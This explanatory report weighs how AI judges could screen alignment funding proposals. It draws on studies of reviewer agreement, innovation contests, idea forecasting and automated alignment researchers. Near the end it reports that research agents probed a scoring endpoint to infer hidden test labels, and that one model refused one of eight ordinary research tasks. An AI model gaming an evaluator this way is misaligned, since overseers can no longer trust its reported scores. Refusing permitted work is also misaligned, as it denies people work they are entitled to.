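Reviewers seem to agree more readily about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of the poorer cases but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because few scores clear a strict threshold, so two reviewers will often agree on rejection by chance. Still, the statisticians who studied the full range of NIH applications also found that reviewers separated applications better at the bottom than at the top. Both results fit the case for using human or AI judgments to screen out weak proposals.

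### How many reviewers are enough

Averaging several reviewers helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If a single review has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviews:

R = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.2, which is typical of the Norwegian funders, the formula predicts that averages of three reviewers' scores will agree at 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 0.43. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers, since 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8. The formula also fits the Wisconsin panels well. Individual reviewers there agreed at 0.084, so the formula predicts 0.22 for averages of three, and the panels' averages before discussion agreed at 0.23.

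Forscher and colleagues report a reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers together, which corresponds to only about 0.08 for a single reviewer. The table compares the three starting points.

| Source of the single-review figure | One reviewer | Three | Twelve | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Typical Norwegian funder (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
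| NIH, applications of every quality | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

At a reliability of 0.43, if two separate panels of three reviewers each picked ten proposals from the same 100, they would have about three picks in common, assuming normally distributed scores. Two panels of sixteen would have fewer than six in common.

#### Sixteen people and one AI judge

Running an AI judge sixteen times takes far less effort than recruiting sixteen reviewers, but the formula doesn't apply to those runs. It assumes independent errors, and repeated runs of one model share the same systematic errors.

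Hesselberg and colleagues divide errors in reviewers' scores into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Level noise is a reviewer's tendency to be harsh or lenient about everything. Pattern noise is a reviewer's own reaction to particular proposals, such as harshness towards quantitative work. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores that one reviewer would give the same proposal on two different days. Averaging the scores of sixteen people reduces all three, because people differ in all these respects, whereas averaging sixteen runs of one model reduces only occasion noise. The model's level noise doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every proposal's score equally, but its pattern noise remains in full.

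Suppose, for illustration, that real differences in quality make up 20% of the variance in single scores, pattern noise 50% and occasion noise 30%. When sixteen people's scores are averaged, quality makes up 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/16), or 80%, of the variance in the averages. When sixteen runs of one judge are averaged, it makes up 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3/16), or 28%, and more runs cannot raise it above 29%. Yet if the funder repeated the sixteen runs with the same judge, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.97.

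How disagreement among AI judges splits by source is unknown, and the split surely differs between models. Among people, level noise, meaning differences in reviewers' general harshness or leniency, seems to be the smallest source. When Hesselberg and colleagues removed it from the Norwegian scores, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Sixteen different models would do better than one model asked sixteen times, but only to the extent that their scoring tendencies differ. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since sixteen specialists trained in the same field may share its fashions.

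### Whether the scores predict anything

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly, they could still favor the wrong work. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) examined 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the top 20% of applications. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in how many publications and citations the grants produced. Given a more productive grant and a less productive one, the scores would identify the more productive one about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible ranking, 17% produced no citations.

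The data came from an analysis published the year before, which had reached a much more favourable conclusion. Two economists followed 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. They controlled for each applicant's publication record, previous grants, career stage and institution, so reviewers must have seen something in the applications that a CV wouldn't show.

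These findings conflict less than they seem to. The average grant in the economists' data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, or 0.08 of a standard deviation. The 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues report corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, which is nearly the same size. An agency that awards thousands of grants will benefit from an effect this small, but anyone choosing between two strong applications will barely notice it. This is why Fang and colleagues and Forscher and colleagues both suggest drawing lots among the good applications.

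A correlation of 0.09 is less than half that of the weak judge in the earlier table on selection. It would probably be higher over a full pool of applications, since Fang and colleagues studied only the top fifth and accept that reviewers can tell the strongest applications from the rest. But nobody can measure it over a full pool, because rejected applications mostly don't become projects. Citations are also a rough measure of value. Reviewers may have correctly given high scores to some important work that few people cited, and those scores would look like mistakes in the data.

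### What an AI judge could match, and what it could learn

If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, an AI judge whose scores correlate with a reviewer's at 0.2 predicts them as well as another reviewer would. Matching a single reviewer is therefore a low standard, and it may be no higher in alignment, where researchers also disagree about which proposals are good. A funder should ask whether the judge can match the average of several independent reviewers or, better, predict research results.

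Low agreement also limits how well any judge can score on a test. A judge that exactly predicted the average of a thousand reviewers would have a correlation of about √0.2 = 0.45 with a single reviewer, and about √0.43 = 0.65 with the average of three. It would be right about 65% of the time on pairs of proposals that one reviewer had ranked. A judge with 60% accuracy on such pairs may therefore be close to the limit, and one with 80% has probably learned that reviewer's personal preferences.

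Noisy reviewer scores are less of a problem for training an AI judge than for testing one, provided there are many scores from many reviewers. A model trained on thousands of scores can average out individual quirks and come closer to the collective view than most of the reviewers it learned from, which would be an improvement on a three-person panel. It would still learn the errors reviewers share, and the NIH results suggest that even the collective view is a poor predictor of which strong proposal will do best.

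Labels from a single round of scoring are also noisy because people don't score the same idea consistently. In one study, 63 researchers each rated a set of AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, then later rated the same human-written idea among new AI-generated ones. Their two scores for it correlated only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 to 0.74. Different grant reviewers agree much less than this, perhaps because much of their disagreement comes from stable personal preferences, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The human-written idea scored 0.44 points higher on average the second time, which could be chance.

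Between the two rounds, the team fitted an AI system to the first set of scores and used it to select ideas for the second. The fitted system predicted first-round scores much better than an unfitted version did, and the ideas it selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But when the team subtracted the change in each person's score for an idea that was repeated unchanged in both rounds, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The team concludes that fitting a system to human judgments from a single point in time brings only temporary gains. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest real improvement, but without the repeated idea the team would have reported a gain it had no good evidence for. A funder who retrains a judge on each round's scores could take the same precaution by including a few old proposals in every round.

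## What innovation contests show about AI screening

In an innovation contest, a company or charity announces a problem, invites ideas from anyone, and rewards the best ones. Several research teams have had both people and AI judges assess the same contest entries, whereas the grant studies compared people only with other people.

*Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?*, later published as *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, describes the process at Hyve, a firm that runs contests for clients such as Lufthansa and Volkswagen. Each contest asks one question and usually stays open for 30 to 80 days. Experts, mostly from the client, rate every idea on a five-point scale and shortlist 12 to 30. A jury of five to ten senior people then picks the winners. An alignment fund has much the same job, with many short texts to judge and few qualified readers. Contests also produce a record of what the experts chose,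 which researchers can use as labels.

### Removing weak ideas from 21 contests

The Hyve study covered 4,191 ideas from 21 contests and labeled each idea by whether experts had shortlisted it. The researchers preferred this label to the jury's choice partly because Hyve's managers trusted the shortlist more, and partly because only 12 winners were on record, too few for a model to learn from.

The researchers used LASSO regression, not a language model. LASSO is a statistical method that drops features that add little to the prediction. The researchers computed 14 simple features for each idea, such as its length and how closely its author's contacts on the platform were connected. They fitted the regression on 20 contests, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every contest had served as the test.

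Only one feature survived in all 21 rounds. The researchers call it word atypicality:

atypicality = 1 − (words the idea shares with the other ideas ÷ all words in either).

The other ideas together contain far more words than any single idea, so the fraction's denominator hardly changes from one idea to the next. The measure therefore mostly counts how many different words an idea shares with the rest of the contest. Short or off-topic ideas share few words with the others and score badly. Counting an idea's words worked almost as well, though contestants could easily game that rule by padding their entries.

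Given one shortlisted idea and one that missed the shortlist, the model ranked the shortlisted one higher about 73% of the time. This was useful for screening, though not enough to pick out the experts' favourites. Discarding the lowest-scoring 44% of ideas lost only 14% of the shortlisted ones, whereas a random cut would have lost 44%. Hyve's director had said clients would accept losing 15% of the good ideas to discard just 25% of all ideas.

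The researchers also report a two-step version that removed 21% of ideas and kept all 12 winners. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random cut of that size would keep every winner about 6% of the time, and the researchers tried 3,283 settings for the first step alone.

#### The 22nd contest

A consumer-goods company then supplied a new contest of 2,947 ideas, from which its own experts had shortlisted 54 and funded five. The company also paid Hyve's experts to review all the ideas without knowing which ones its own experts had chosen. They approved 1,125, including only one of the five funded ideas. Using word atypicality alone, the researchers could discard as many ideas as Hyve's experts had rejected, 62% of the pool, and keep all five funded ones.

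Five ideas is a tiny sample, but a random ranking would do this well less than 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Hyve's experts. The company had hired them because it thought it could make better use of the ideas, so they weren't trying to guess what the insiders liked. Their disagreement with the insiders about which ideas were good doesn't show that they were wrong.

The model may also have learned to recognise good writing more than good ideas. Word atypicality correlated at −0.31 with experts' ratings of how well an idea was communicated, but at only −0.19 with their ratings of sales potential. No main text or network measure correlated with innovativeness more strongly than −0.12. The researchers accept that experts and model may both favour ideas that their authors described clearly and in detail.

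### How much a language model adds

Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, used a much larger dataset of 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers. They combined a language model's output with a machine-learning model trained on experts' past ratings, with clients' final selections as the label. They estimate that this system could cut evaluation effort by 28.4%.

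Most of that reduction came from weighting the experts' scores to better match what clients wanted. Yang and colleagues credit the language model with 3.8% of the reduction. Taken literally, this is about one of the 28.4 percentage points. If they mean 3.8 percentage points, it is about an eighth of the reduction. Either way, a funder could get most of the benefit by keeping good records of its reviewers' scores.

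The language model was more useful as a substitute for people. Yang and colleagues estimate that it could make five of ten experts redundant, compared with three for machine learning alone. The experts it could best replicate weren't necessarily the worst ones, so how easy a reviewer is to imitate is a poor guide to how good they are.

### Climate proposals and specialised knowledge

Advertisers' contests require little technical knowledge, but alignment proposals require a lot. *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters. The researchers took 104 proposals, 26 from each of four contests on MIT Climate CoLab, an online platform for ideas about climate change. Fourteen people ranked the contests from least specialised (changing public attitudes) to most specialised (supplying energy). The researchers labelled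 each proposal by whether a jury, typically of two to five experts, had sent it through to the semi-final.

The judges were 143 paid online workers and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Both rated each proposal from 1 to 4 on whether it should advance. Gimpel and colleagues set a pass mark of 2.5. GPT-3.5 rated nearly every proposal about 3.5, so all 104 passed. The judges that Ho and colleagues tested were similarly lenient and approved most weak experimental designs. Gimpel and colleagues then ranked the proposals by GPT-3.5's average rating and passed as many as the workers had.

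The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of the jury's passes that the judge also passed, and the share of the jury's rejections that it also rejected. A judge that passes everything scores 50%.

| Contest, from least to most specialised | Online workers, fixed pass mark | Online workers, ranked | GPT-3.5, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | 79% | 77% | 80% |
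| Adaptation to climate change | 56% | 66% | 74% |
| Land use | 50% | 54% | 69% |
| Energy supply | 50% | 69% | 76% |

With a fixed pass mark, the online workers did well on the least specialised contest but no better than chance on the two most specialised ones, where they passed every proposal. They also seem to have relied more on presentation as the subject got harder. In the energy contest, one extra point for presentation multiplied the odds that a worker would advance a proposal by about 11, compared with about 4 in the contest on attitudes.

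GPT-3.5's results, once ranked, showed no clear decline with specialisation. Gimpel and colleagues conclude that specialisation doesn't affect the model's performance, but with only 26 proposals per contest they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model beat the workers in every contest, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Asking it to compare proposals in pairs didn't help, and its accuracy on the energy contest fell from 76% to 53%, though that could be chance.

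Agreement of 69% to 80% may be better than it looks, because the label comes from a small jury, and grant panels of similar size often disagree. A newer model would probably do better, although the set-up seems to matter as much as the model. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached moderate agreement with experts only when researchers gave it a fixed framework and worked examples.

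### Why rejecting is easier than choosing

Part of the reason is that good ideas are rare, so almost any rejection is correct, while a selection method has to be very accurate for even half of its picks to be good. At its best setting in the 22nd Hyve contest, the word-atypicality model discarded 61% of the ideas and lost 24% of the shortlisted ones. Of the roughly 1,800 ideas it discarded, 13 (0.7%) had been shortlisted, compared with 41 (3.6%) of the roughly 1,150 it kept. The company would rarely have been wrong to reject a discarded idea, but if it had funded the remaining ideas at random, 96% of its money would have gone to ideas its experts had turned down.

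The same arithmetic can make a judge look better at rejecting proposals than it is. Gimpel and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 identified poor proposals more reliably than good ones. But their ranking method passes about as many proposals as the jury did, so the numbers of wrong passes and wrong rejections are about equal. Those errors are a smaller share of whichever group is larger, which makes the model look more reliable on that group. In the land-use contest, where the jury passed exactly half of the proposals, the model's passes and rejections were both right 69% of the time.

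Weak ideas are also easier to recognize from the text than outstanding ones. The weak ideas in the Hyve contests tended to be short, undeveloped or unrelated to the client's problem, all of which a reader can see. One serious flaw is enough to reject an idea, but an outstanding idea has to meet many requirements at once. A reader can't judge some of these from the text, such as whether customers will want the product.

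### What AI advice does to human screeners

In these studies the AI judge worked alone, but many funders would show its verdict to a person who makes the decision. Lane and colleagues tested this arrangement in their experiment with MIT Solve. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners, mostly students, to decide which of 48 entries should advance, out of the 531 submitted to a 2024 contest on health equity. Depending on the condition, screeners saw no advice, GPT-4's verdicts, or its verdicts with written reasons. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per entry.

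Screeners passed 68% of the entries without advice, 62% when they saw GPT-4's verdicts, and 57% when they also saw its reasons. AI advice made them 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it failed an entry on objective grounds, such as the lack of a prototype. When it failed an entry on subjective grounds, such as low overall quality, the reasons made screeners about 12 points more likely to follow its recommendation. The advice influenced experts as much as other screeners.

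These figures measure GPT-4's influence, not its accuracy. If it had rejected entries at random, people who trusted it would also have failed more entries.

GPT-4's severity also depended partly on the pass threshold. Lane and colleagues counted a criterion as met only if GPT-4 estimated at least a 75% chance that the entry met it. They chose this threshold because the organisers wanted to remove over half of the entries, and GPT-4 passed only 20 of the 48. With a low enough threshold, the same model might have made the screeners more lenient.

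The team made one check on accuracy, using ratings from the contest's external judges. Screeners who saw only verdicts chose better entries than those who saw reasons or had no advice. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports a slightly different result, that both kinds of advice improved on unaided screening but reasons didn't improve the choices any further. So the advice probably helped, at least as judged by the external ratings. Reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice without improving their choices. The later paper also reports some evidence for MIT Solve's worry that reasons lead people to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

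*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar problem in hiring. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers and saw no AI reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more but rely less on what only they knew. This matters to a funder because a human reviewer is most useful when they know something the AI judge doesn't, for example that another team tried the same experiment last year and gave up.

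### Tests against later outcomes

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested predictions against money raised, whereas every label discussed so far has been somebody's opinion. They asked 19 language models to compare pairs of technology projects and predict which would raise more. The 30 projects were still raising funds on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, and had all launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the result. The models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, roughly the length of the main answer in an AISI application. A group of 346 managers compared the same pairs, and three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects.

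Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor managed 67%, the managers' combined ranking 56%, and the weakest investor 52%. Gemini's lead over the best investor could be partly luck, because the sample was small and Gemini was the best of 19 models. But several versions of GPT-5 did nearly as well, and both they and Gemini were again among the strongest models on a second set of 26 projects. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the result was less accurate than Gemini's alone.

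Much of the task was easy, at least in hindsight. Seventeen of the 30 projects were apps, websites or other software, and none of these raised more than $15,600, while eight of the 13 physical products did. A judge that always picked the physical product, and guessed at random when both projects were of the same kind, would have ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor. The leading models clearly beat this rule, so they must have used other information too. But a funder choosing among similar alignment proposals may not have such an obvious distinction to rely on.

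Most outcomes take longer than a Kickstarter campaign. Testing judges on old cases avoids the wait, but such tests are easy to get wrong. *VCBench* (2025) reports that several of nine models beat leading venture-capital firms at predicting which founders would succeed, based on anonymised profiles. *DealsFlow* (2026), a paper on a system for sorting investment proposals, notes that successful companies gather press coverage while failed ones often disappear. A model may also remember the winners from its training, and the data may leave out many of the losers. *VCBench* estimates that anonymising the profiles removed over 90% of the risk that someone could identify a founder, but this addresses only some of these problems.

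### When a few ideas hold most of the value

Two of the 30 Kickstarter projects, a ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each evaluator's five favourites raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The best investor's picks captured 50% and the managers' picks 85%, even though the investor had ranked the whole set much more accurately. The managers had both of the largest projects in their top five. The investor had only one, and anyone who left out either project could capture at most 66%.

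How much a funder loses by wrongly discarding a good proposal depends on how good its replacement is. Suppose a funder has ten grants to award and discards one of the ten best proposals. If the eleventh is nearly as good, the funder loses little. But if one proposal is worth 100 and every other is worth 1, the best ten are worth 109 together, and a funder who discards the top one ends up with a total of 10.

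If the screen rejects 14% of good proposals, as in the 21 Hyve contests, this funder would lose about 13% of the round's value on average. It would lose nearly everything in about one round in seven and almost nothing in the rest.

This assumes that the screen is as likely to discard the top proposal as any other good one. The risk of losing the top proposal is smaller if outstanding ideas are easy to recognise, and larger if they look strange. Screening on word atypicality penalises ideas whose wording differs from the rest, and the MIT Solve finding about unconventional entries also gives some reason to worry. The Hyve contests have too few recorded winners to settle the question, with 12 in the first 21 contests and five in the 22nd.

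### What carries over to alignment

How well screening works depends on how much of the pool is visibly weak. Hyve's contests were open to the public, and its managers knew the contests attracted many poor entries. Applicants to an alignment fund are more likely to be specialists, and they can use language models to present weak ideas well. A funder therefore shouldn't expect to discard 44% of its applications as safely as Hyve could, particularly if its judge relies on length and vocabulary.

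Two practical findings should carry over more easily. A judge that gives every proposal a passing score on a fixed scale may still rank them usefully, and a funder with a fixed budget needs a ranking anyway. Showing reviewers the judge's reasons will make them agree with it more, so their agreement is poor evidence that the judge is right.

The labels transfer least well to alignment research. An advertiser runs a contest to find ideas it likes, so its choice is close to the contest's goal. Even the Kickstarter totals record what backers liked, since most backers paid before they could try the product. An alignment fund wants research that works, and its experts' preferences are only a proxy for that.

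Gimpel and colleagues defend expert juries as the closest available substitute for ground truth when it takes years to learn whether a solution works, and the same may be true of alignment. But a test that uses the jury's verdicts as labels can only show how well an AI judge imitates the jury. If the AI judge picks a good proposal that the jury missed, the test counts it as an error.

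## Whether AI can predict which research ideas will work

Experimental results are a more demanding label than a jury's verdict because they can show that the jury was wrong. They also take more work to collect, since someone has to carry out the idea first. Most tests of AI judges therefore rely on people's opinions of the written idea.

### Ratings before and after the work

A team at Stanford measured how reliable such opinions are. In 2024, it asked natural language processing researchers to rate ideas for new prompting methods without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, so an AI judge helped choose which of its ideas the raters saw. The raters found the AI ideas more novel than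 those of human experts.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how research ideas written by AI and by people turned out when researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the topics that researcher preferred. AI had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

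| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Human ideas scored higher afterwards, though with 43 projects that could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores dropped more than the human ideas' scores, a difference that is statistically significant on all four measures.

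Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons, high running costs and poorly chosen metrics. Six of the AI ideas had included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusion. Selection may also explain part of the drop. Picking the top few from thousands of ideas by an imperfect measure tends to favor ideas whose scores are too high, and nobody had selected the human ideas in a similar way.

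Experts' scores for an idea before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated on most measures. For the AI-generated ideas, excitement beforehand had a moderately negative correlation with excitement afterwards. Some of this is noise, because each paper had only four or five reviewers and reviewers disagree a lot. Still, an AI judge that perfectly reproduced these experts' initial scores would have learned little about which ideas would work.

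### Learning from published results

Wen, Si and colleagues trained their judge on benchmark results. Each example states a research goal, such as jailbreaking a model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse), lists the benchmarks that measure success, and describes two methods. The judge has to predict which method does better on more of the benchmarks.

The team took its examples from conference papers, so it didn't have to run any experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the methods and their scores. The team only paired methods from the same paper, because different papers may test under different conditions. It dropped pairs that tied or had fewer than three benchmarks. Papers tend to describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfavourably, so the team took each rival's description from the paper that introduced it. The descriptions left out all results.

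This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of the team's base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. The most common mistake was misjudging whether a higher score on a metric was better or worse. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper about attacks but a bad one in a paper about defences.

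Before answering, the judge searches earlier papers. It writes a query, fetches 15 papers, summarises them with the question in mind, discards the irrelevant ones and repeats this until it has enough. Searching helped only when the summaries covered the whole paper. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without search, 53.0% with full summaries and 38.8% with abstracts, which pushed it towards older ideas.

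On the whole test set, GPT-4.1 with search scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 labels raised its score to 77.0%, but a funder using this version would get a verdict with no explanation. When the team trained the model to write out its reasoning first, using reasoning that GPT-4.1 had generated, it scored 48.0%. The team suspects that most of that reasoning was unsound.

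When both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, a judge could often pick the winner without understanding either idea, just by recognizing which one is new, because authors rarely publish a paper in which their own method loses. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy changed little with whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other features that the judge might be relying on, such as heavier mathematics or a narrower focus, and tested 289 of them. The judge's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed to the loser. The judge may therefore rely somewhat on such features, but it is still fairly accurate when they point to the loser.

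### How much a guess scores

These percentages can't simply be compared with 50%, because Wen, Si and colleagues used a strict rule. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge picked the right idea both times. Under this rule:

- a judge that always picks the idea listed first scores 0%
- a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%
- a judge that guesses once and sticks to its guess scores 50%.

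The team's description of the untrained models as no better than random guessing is right only if those models nearly always gave the same answer in both orders, and judges often don't. Suppose GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of the pairs. Given its score of 51.9%, it would have been right on about 65% of those, and its overall accuracy would be 62% if contradictory answers counted as half right instead of wrong. Fine-tuning clearly helped a lot, but the untrained models may have been more accurate than their scores suggest.

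### Forty-five pairs and twenty-five experts

The comparison with people used 45 language-processing pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment. Five expert researchers judged the pairs in each topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote scored 48.9%. The AI system scored 64.4% on the same pairs, which were harder than average for it.

The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from about 50% to 77% for the system and from 35% to 63% for the experts. Since both judged the same pairs, a more sensitive test would look only at the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. A lead of seven is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were nine or fewer such pairs. If the two sides' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 23.

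The system is probably better than the panels, but 45 pairs are too few to be confident of that, let alone of the size of the gap. The strict rule lowered the system's score, because the system had to be right twice and the experts only once. But when the team kept only the best expert on each topic, the experts' accuracy rose to 60.0%, or 27 pairs, just two fewer than the system. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the team chose the best experts by their results on these same pairs.

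The experts also agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. On average, they agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, while five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Grant reviewers show a similar lack of agreement when choosing among strong applications.

Wen, Si and colleagues ran a final test on 33 results from the Stanford project, each comparing a new idea with a standard method. The results were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised them. It predicted 21 correctly, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 78%. A rule that always picked the more common winner would also have beaten 50%, so how good this score is depends on how often the new ideas won.

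### A smaller model, and other fields

Mule and colleagues built a larger dataset from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods on benchmarks. Each of the dataset's 11,488 pairs concerns a single benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, and it scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs under the same strict rule. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1% when given the most time to reason. The fine-tuned model scored about 85% on pairs with a wide gap in performance and 71% on the closest pairs.

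GPT-5's score counts against the idea that only trained judges can do this task. But the test is a weaker test of forecasting than the one by Wen, Si and colleagues, because Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model trained on ideas as recent as those in the test. Both models' original training data may also have included some of the published results.

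How well the skill transfers to new fields matters more for alignment, which has few labels. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from outside language processing, on subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 45.7% and GPT-5's to 46.0%. Mule and colleagues see real transfer in these scores because they count 25% as guessing. But on the original test, the fine-tuned model gave the same answer in both orders for over 85% of pairs. If it was equally consistent on the new subjects, it was right on at most about 54% of the pairs where its answer was stable, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new set also included near-ties, which may be why GPT-5 did worse too.

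The model did better on the test pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues, scoring 63.4%, though their own fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had scored 77%. A version trained to reason before answering reached 67.5%, but its written reasons were often reduced to a remark that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Favoring the more recent idea would be a good way to guess the winner when a paper compares its own method with older ones, but it would not help a funder, whose applicants are all proposing something new.

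### Trying ideas instead of judging them

If forecasts are this uncertain, a laboratory might prefer to run the experiments instead. In two studies, AI agents received an alignment problem and a metric for judging results, then tried one idea after another.

In the April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored their nine agents' methods for training a strong model under a weaker one as

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher),

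where each term is an accuracy. The value is 0 if the strong student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and sometimes worked out the test labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the score went up. Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The researchers took two methods the agents had developed for judging chat responses and tried them on checking mathematics and code. One method worked on both, while the other failed on code.

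The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with more familiar safety problems and included a comparison with human ideas. It covered ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Teams of five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced each problem in a small model. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so it scored zero if it left any one of them unimproved. It also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

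For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and the team implemented each one faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This result is weaker evidence about the quality of AI ideas than it may seem, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. At that pace, the agents had probably tried about 20 methods by the time they overtook the best human idea. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. One round of debugging might have changed that.

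The study is better evidence for trying many ideas. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting graphics cards, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. If the first idea makes little difference after a hundred cheap trials, a judge that picks it well isn't very useful.

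It is less clear whether variety can replace judgment. In April, agents that each started with a different research direction did much better than agents without assigned directions. In August, how broadly agents explored showed no relation to their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a longer account of the August study, also describes giving each of five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. These teams began with more variety, but lost it within about 20 methods and finished no better than the others.

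Trial and error still involves some judging. In the August study, each agent ranked a few candidate methods before every experiment and developed only the one it ranked highest. But each choice took about half an hour of training time to test, and the agent could see the result before choosing again.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models make this kind of repeated choice. It includes eight open-ended AI research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and defending models against adversarial prompts. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. This keeps the tested model's programming skill out of the measurement as far as possible. Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics card.

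The main measure is a compute multiplier. It is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave each task to at least two of them, and used the best attempt as the standard. The experts worked with the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments.

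Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the experts on the same seven tasks barely changed the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the forecasting results from 2025 may well understate what current models can do.

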